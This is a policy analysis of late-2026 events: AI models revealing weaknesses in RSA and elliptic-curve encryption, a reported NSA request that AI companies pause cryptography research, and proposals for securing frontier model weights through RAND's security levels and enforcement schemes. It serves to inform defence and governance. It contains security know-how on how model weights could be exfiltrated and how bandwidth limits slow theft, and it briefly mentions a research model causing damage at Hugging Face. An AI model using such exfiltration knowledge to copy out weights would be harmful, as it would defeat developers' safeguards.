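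None of the agencies named the affected methods, but NSA guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that commonly secure websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Outsiders used this list to guess where the weakness was, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of their guesses. One respected developer of encryption software inferred from the guidance which family of methods was weak. The head of Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The secrecy therefore gave limited protection against a skilled adversary who could read the same list, while ordinary organisations had to rely on posts on X. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

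NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement on 3 December. According to Soghoian, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised to retire the old ones earlier, but did not appear to address the private findings.

### Did the NSA stop the research?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and then confine it to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report and places the request several weeks earlier.

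Two days later the companies released a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The statement does not mention a pause.

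On 6 December Reuters went further, in a report carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had come to a near standstill in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering further rules:

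- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI
- a "first look" for the NSA at any significant finding

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one field.

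Three news organisations reported the request from their own sources, so it is well supported. How far the companies complied is less certain, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement says, in the present tense, that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so they may still run routine tests but no longer develop what they find into working attacks.

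### The events compared with the 2024 procedure

| Step | Proposal by O'Brien and colleagues | What happened in 2026 | Already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Developers, agencies and outside researchers test models | The companies found the weaknesses in their own tests | Yes |
| Reporting | One coordinator, with duties and legal protections for finders | The companies volunteered the findings to the NSA and CAISI | Partly, through CAISI's testing agreements |
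| Sorting | Shared questions and categories | The government assessed the threat "in consultation with" the companies, by criteria it has not published | No |
| Warning | The coordinator alerts a lead agency and its working group | Three agencies issued a public warning, and some companies received private briefings | The agencies existed, but no public rule governed who got a briefing |
| Acting | Defenders use the head start to prepare | Operators began to speed up their move to new encryption | Yes, because of quantum computers |
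| Publishing | After defenders have had time to respond | The companies and the government negotiated what to say, with no announced date for the details | No |

The companies reported voluntarily and, by their account, quickly. This only slightly weakens the expectation that developers will hide embarrassing capabilities, because the flaws were in other people's mathematics and reporting them did not make the companies' products look defective. A company might be slower to report that its released model helps novices make pathogens.

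Defenders were also lucky to have a replacement ready. Governments and companies had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and in June Trump had signed a separate Executive Order 14412 to speed up the change. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore bring their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a model had shown an equally serious new capability in biology, there might have been no replacement, and an early warning would have been much less useful.

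The pause was an addition to the procedure. None of the seven recommendations by O'Brien and colleagues involves an agency asking a finder to stop looking. O'Brien and colleagues assume the main problem is getting information to the government, so their recommendations do little to restrain the government once it has the information.

### Reporting to an agency that breaks codes

A weakness in common encryption makes it harder for the NSA to protect American secrets and easier for it to read foreign ones. If the agency asks a company not to disclose such a weakness, outsiders cannot tell from the request which of the two it is trying to do.

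It is also possible that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say who found them first.

The United States has a procedure for this conflict, at least for software. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) applies when the government learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, and representatives of several agencies weigh the benefits of fixing it against those of exploiting it. The policy favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Keeping a flaw secret can hurt the people an agency protects if attackers obtain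 it. The first Trump administration published the policy under pressure after the government lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used on a large scale, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

In principle, the charter could cover the cryptography findings. It refers to flaws in "information systems and technologies", a phrase broad enough to include an encryption method, and the government did learn of the findings. No agency has announced whether they went through the process.

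Even if they did, the process would be a weak safeguard. The NSA serves as its secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. More importantly, the charter governs what the government discloses about flaws it knows of. It was not designed for a case in which an agency asks a private company that found a flaw to stay silent or stop working. The NSA could still discourage the next discovery even if the agencies voted for disclosure.

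The NSA's proposed "first look" would make the conflict worse. Researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the maker first because the maker can fix it. Under the proposal, the agency with the most to gain from exploiting a weakness would learn of it before the people who have to replace the encryption.

Good evidence also supports the agency. VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. An agency whose only aim was to keep reading foreign messages would have been very unlikely to tell the world to change its encryption. The evidence is not conclusive, because the companies also knew about the weaknesses and the secret might not have lasted. The agency would also still benefit from any old messages it had stored.

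A fairly simple remedy would be to send every such report to NIST, CISA and the NSA at the same time, and to set a date by which the agencies must either warn the affected users or justify the delay to a body that does no spying. The companies' reports to CAISI, which is part of NIST, were a step in this direction. But CAISI had no permanent head by then, and the NSA became the government's main source of technical advice to the public. Soghoian thinks NIST should have that role. This seems right, because NIST writes the civilian standards and has no reason to want them weak.

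### Should the research slow down?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Attempts to break encryption also make it stronger, because people have reason to trust a method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she thinks the recent findings do not show that current encryption is failing, but do make it more urgent to build systems that can switch methods easily.

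The reported delay partly supports her argument. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the delay was about two-thirds of the lead. Using UK AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months on hacking tests, it would be roughly 30% to 50%. Nobody has published an estimate of the lag in cryptography. Under any of these estimates, a year-long pause would give foreign developers time to catch up.

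The NSA has not publicly explained its request, but there is a good case for it. Adversaries have already recorded encrypted messages, which new encryption cannot protect. Those messages stay secret only while nobody has a practical attack, and each year without one leaves more of their contents outdated. Defenders already know that they should replace RSA and elliptic curves. A second or third weakness in the same methods would not change that advice much, but it would be very useful to anyone who stole it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the research. A mathematical result may fit in a short document, which makes it far easier to steal than a model's weights.

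OpenAI's Sam Altman accepts that this is the government's decision. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. But AI researchers and cryptographers had complained to Reuters' sources about the pause.

Each argument is convincing for a different kind of research. The NSA's case applies to methods that everyone is about to abandon, where more detail mostly helps attackers, but not to the new methods, because no one has years of recorded secrets protected by them yet and a weakness found now would be much easier to correct. Anthropic's model, for example, found a weakness in HAWK before anyone depended on it. In July, Green welcomed the timing because a powerful way to test candidates for the new encryption had arrived while the world was still choosing among them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

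A restriction on attacks against the old methods, with an end date tied to the migration, would therefore be defensible, but a general pause would not, because it would stop people from testing the encryption the NSA is telling everyone to adopt. It is unclear which the agency asked for. Anthropic's cryptography research had reportedly been on hold since October, but the company published its work on post-quantum standards on 30 November, so it had either finished that work earlier or had permission to continue.

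Security clearances would be a poor way to decide who may see such findings. International teams designed most of the post-quantum standards, and many of the people best able to find weaknesses in those standards could not get an American clearance. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

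## Proposals for common security and safeguard standards

Intelligence officials worried that China would steal the cryptography research. Anyone who stole the model used to produce it could repeat that research and do much else. But no binding federal standard specifies how well a company must protect a frontier model.

A common standard would have to specify how companies test models, how they protect model weights and shared test data, which safeguards a given capability requires, and who checks compliance. Proposals are most developed for protecting weights, for which the research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels.

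| What a standard must settle | Nearest thing to agreement in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How to test models | NIST's draft guidance on uplift; the NSA's classified hacking benchmark | A final text, and a public rule on attempts and budgets |
| How to protect weights | RAND's security levels | An official version that auditors can apply |
| How to protect shared test data | The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biology | Rules for other subjects and for governments' own questions |
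| Which safeguards a capability requires | The Forum members' similar thresholds for biological weapons | An agreed meaning of "significantly", and agreed consequences |
| Who checks | Outside auditors, whom leading companies agreed to hire by the end of December | A shared audit standard and a way to accredit auditors |

These gaps depend on one another. For example, requiring companies to tighten security once a model becomes dangerous at hacking does little until they agree on how to test models' hacking abilities.

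### RAND's security levels

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the data, computing and engineering that went into a model. Someone who copies them can run the model without safeguards for little more than the cost of the computers. RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should usually stop, and each level includes all the measures in the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
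|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; outsiders test the defences |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
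| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

To set the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing employees. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally put each protective measure in the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use the method that the measure blocks. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do, so the top levels are the least certain.

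Limits on how fast data can leave are one example of an SL4 measure. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. But a thief who controls 100 such machines, each with its own copy of the weights, could finish in under six hours. A standard would therefore have to limit the total flow as well as the flow from each machine.

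In its definitions, RAND writes that a system can "likely" stop certain attackers, but gives no probability. Its feasibility estimates also concern a single operation, and RAND notes that the overall chance of a theft rises with the number of attempts. A company that has a 95% chance of stopping each operation and faces ten independent ones a year has about a 40% chance of losing its weights within the year. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

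### Turning the levels into a standard

Several groups are trying to write standards that auditors could use. At a July 2026 workshop, part of NIST's effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres, speakers presented a RAND standard for SL3, a data centre framework from CAISI and a design for SL5, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). The group behind the SL5 design has more than 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The first version of the design concentrates on things that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, so that SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029.

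The government's own text is at an earlier stage. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for NIST on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. This is useful groundwork, but an auditor could not yet use it to pass or fail a company.

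Existing security standards cover many of the measures needed to secure frontier AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five established guides and found no detailed standard for several important ones, including monitoring how people and programs use the weights, and vetting investors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. It recommends starting from a proven baseline and adding requirements specific to AI, which should be faster than writing a new standard from scratch.

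*After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, says that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. If that is right, the work is urgent, and most of these companies have not reached SL3, which requires being able to keep out criminal syndicates.

Security measures designed for model weights do little to protect small files. Under the limit of 1 megabyte a second, someone could still copy out a file of 500 test questions almost immediately. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* addresses the same problem for research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. Keeping fewer copies and running tests in secure enclaves, like those OpenMined has tried, would protect test data better.

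### Four ways to enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues describe four arrangements for getting companies to adopt stronger security. They drew on interviews and existing American schemes for protecting things such as chemical plants, medical records and payment cards.

| Arrangement | Why a company would comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for high-risk developers | Fines and orders to stop work | High | High | High |
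| Authorisation for federal use | Access to government customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Its own interest | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They found too little public data on the existing schemes to tell which ones produce the best security.

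Government enforcement would need a new law giving a strengthened CAISI the power to inspect and fine developers. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need protection against attacks by states, and their developers would face regular audits and government penetration tests. This option would cost industry the most, and it would fail if the regulator lacked staff or let its rules become outdated. The office that enforces medical-data rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority over the plants lapsed in 2023. Staffing would be easier for AI because the regulator would mainly oversee a handful of companies, compared with the million or more that handle medical data. Outdated guidance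 would do more damage, because models and methods of attack change within months.

Authorisation for federal use could start without a new law. An accredited assessor would examine each developer that wanted to sell to agencies, and the required security level would depend on the data involved. SL3 might be enough for personnel records, while secret intelligence would need SL5. FedRAMP, the existing scheme for cloud services, works in a similar way, but its approvals were so slow that some agencies used uncertified services. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own security. When auditors checked a sample of contractors in 2019, they found basic failings such as missing multifactor authentication.

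This arrangement also gives the government no influence over a developer that does not sell to it. When the Trump administration ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, it would have given up this influence over a leading developer.

In an industry scheme, a consortium of developers would write the standard, accredit the auditors and publish which companies passed. Developers understand their own systems, so their rules might be more practical than a regulator's, but they also have reasons to keep the rules easy. The payment card industry runs such a scheme, and researchers found that some of the scanning tools it relied on missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes got certificates. Electricity companies also began with voluntary rules, but some did not fully follow them. Their industry body asked Congress for enforcement powers and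 got them in 2005, which is good evidence that concern for reputation had not been enough to make companies comply.

Under self-regulation, companies choose their own practices, and agencies offer help where they are strongest, such as intelligence about attackers, background checks on staff and realistic test attacks. CISA's testers once spent eight months attacking a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three. This costs companies little, but they don't have to accept the help or fix the problems it reveals. The help also has to be relevant, and one industry expert said that agencies send too much technical data that companies can get themselves and too little information that would help executives decide how much to invest.

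### One developer under all four

A hypothetical developer has $1 billion in annual revenue, including $30 million from federal agencies. It used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that is very good at hacking. Its security is at security level 2 (SL2), and 200 employees can copy the model's weights. Reaching SL4 would cost $60 million a year.

Under government enforcement, an inspector finds the problem and gives the company 30 days to fix it. If the company refuses, it is fined. For a critical violation, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, with the total capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. For this company, a 2% cap would be $20 million, which the fines would reach after two days. Paying that would be cheaper than improving its security, so the regulator's power to halt training would matter much more than its power to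 fine.

If the standard applies only to federal suppliers, the company has to spend $60 million to keep $30 million in sales, so it probably gives up the sales. Or it might keep them without spending that much, since SL3 could be enough if agencies use the model only on personnel records. The weights would be just as useful to a foreign thief, so a scheme that bases security requirements on the customer's data can leave a dangerous model badly protected.

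A company that fails an industry consortium's audit and loses its certificate, or never joins the consortium, can keep operating. Its security improves only if large customers insist on a certificate.

If a company regulates itself, it might invite the NSA to try to break in. If the testers reached the model's weights within a week, the alarmed managers might cut the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 20, which costs almost nothing, but postpone the expensive hardware.

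The theft of this model would harm the public much more than it would harm the company, so a company acting in its own interest will spend too little on security. Of the four arrangements, only government enforcement changes that for a developer with few federal customers. Enforcement would work better alongside the NSA's tests, which show a company how attackers would get in.

### Where the American proposals fit

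The main American proposals mix these arrangements. ClearanceJobs reported that House members of both parties released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the same week. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. The last three are proposals to Congress, not bills.

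| Proposal | Nearest arrangement | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | Self-regulation with government help, plus some duties | CAISI evaluates models | None reported |
| OpenAI | Government enforcement | CAISI and an annual outside auditor | No |
| ARI | Government enforcement | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | Yes, for 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
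| Amodei | Government enforcement | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Yes, the government could block risky training |

The draft Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, partly to write voluntary security guidelines. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents and publish their approach to risk and security. Steven Swift, who runs a cybersecurity company, told ClearanceJobs that companies would respond with cautious general statements that change little. For three years, the Act would also stop states from regulating model development. The White House's National Policy Framework of March 2026 likewise favours a single national approach, but it is a policy statement and does not bind developers.

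A separate bill would have the NSA write a security guide for AI developers. The guide alone would not oblige developers to do anything, so the proposal is compatible with self-regulation supported by government. The guide could still be valuable because the NSA knows more about how states break into systems than RAND's interviewees could say publicly.

OpenAI proposes making CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. With its present resources, CAISI could often miss deadlines. The proposal would also require companies to protect unreleased weights, but it limits incident reports to "deployed models", except in cases such as unauthorised access to weights. This reporting duty would probably not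 have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face a few weeks later.

ARI would cover models that companies use only internally. The government would set minimum standards, which could not fall below the previous level of safety. Its examiners would supervise developers much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

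The think tank IFP suggested a different incentive in 2025. The government would help companies build very large data centres quickly, for instance through faster permits, and require strong security in return. This could persuade the hypothetical developer, for which faster construction might be worth far more than its $30 million in federal sales. It would give no incentive to a company that already had all the computing power it needed.

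### Capture, cost and models beyond reach

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Large AI companies could gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or from weak rules that give them official approval. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law.

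The best reply to Sacks's charge is to look at whom each rule covers and who applies it. A rule that covers only the largest developers does not shut out small ones. ARI would let companies advise on the standards but leave the decision to the government. If private examiners eventually took over some of the work, each developer would choose one and the government would assign another, so no developer could rely entirely on its own pick. OpenAI's blueprint has weaker protections. It would let companies release untested models if CAISI missed a deadline, and it would override state laws on frontier safety, including tougher ones. There are legitimate reasons for both provisions (the deadline, for example, keeps an understaffed agency from holding up a product by doing nothing), but they clearly suit OpenAI. Sacks's charge justifies examining particular provisions, but it is a poor argument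 for self-regulation, which leaves the same companies in charge of everything.

The burden on small firms is easier to address. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 25% if it earns $20 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find that security rules keep them out of defence work. ARI would cover only developers that have started or finished training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The scheme that Mitch and colleagues sketch is less careful, because it would require even developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations to register them and meet basic requirements.

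Exempting small firms also has a drawback, because an efficient developer could stay below ARI's computing threshold, as it could under the 2023 reporting duty. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capability, but that requires agreed tests, which do not exist yet.

The hardest objection is that American standards cannot control foreign models or models that people have already downloaded. RAND accepts that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no value. Rosen and Covino put China's AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so even if an American model is perfectly guarded, defenders have less than a year before attackers can get something similar elsewhere.

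A lead of seven to eight months is still worth protecting, because defenders lose all of that time if someone steals the weights on the first day. The lead also starts again with each new model, so a company needs permanently secure facilities rather than extra protection around each launch. The objection is stronger against rules that slow development. Amodei's outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That wait would use up roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the lead, and foreign developers would not have to wait.

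OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using any frontier model, domestic or foreign, that has not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would protect agencies from hidden flaws in a foreign model, but a criminal could still use the same model to attack a hospital.

American open models are different because a domestic standard could apply to them before release. IFP would keep models secure if their abilities strongly favour attackers in areas such as hacking and biotechnology, and would support open release of the rest. This distinction is sensible, but applying it requires testing each model, and the framework under Executive Order 14409 does not cover open models.
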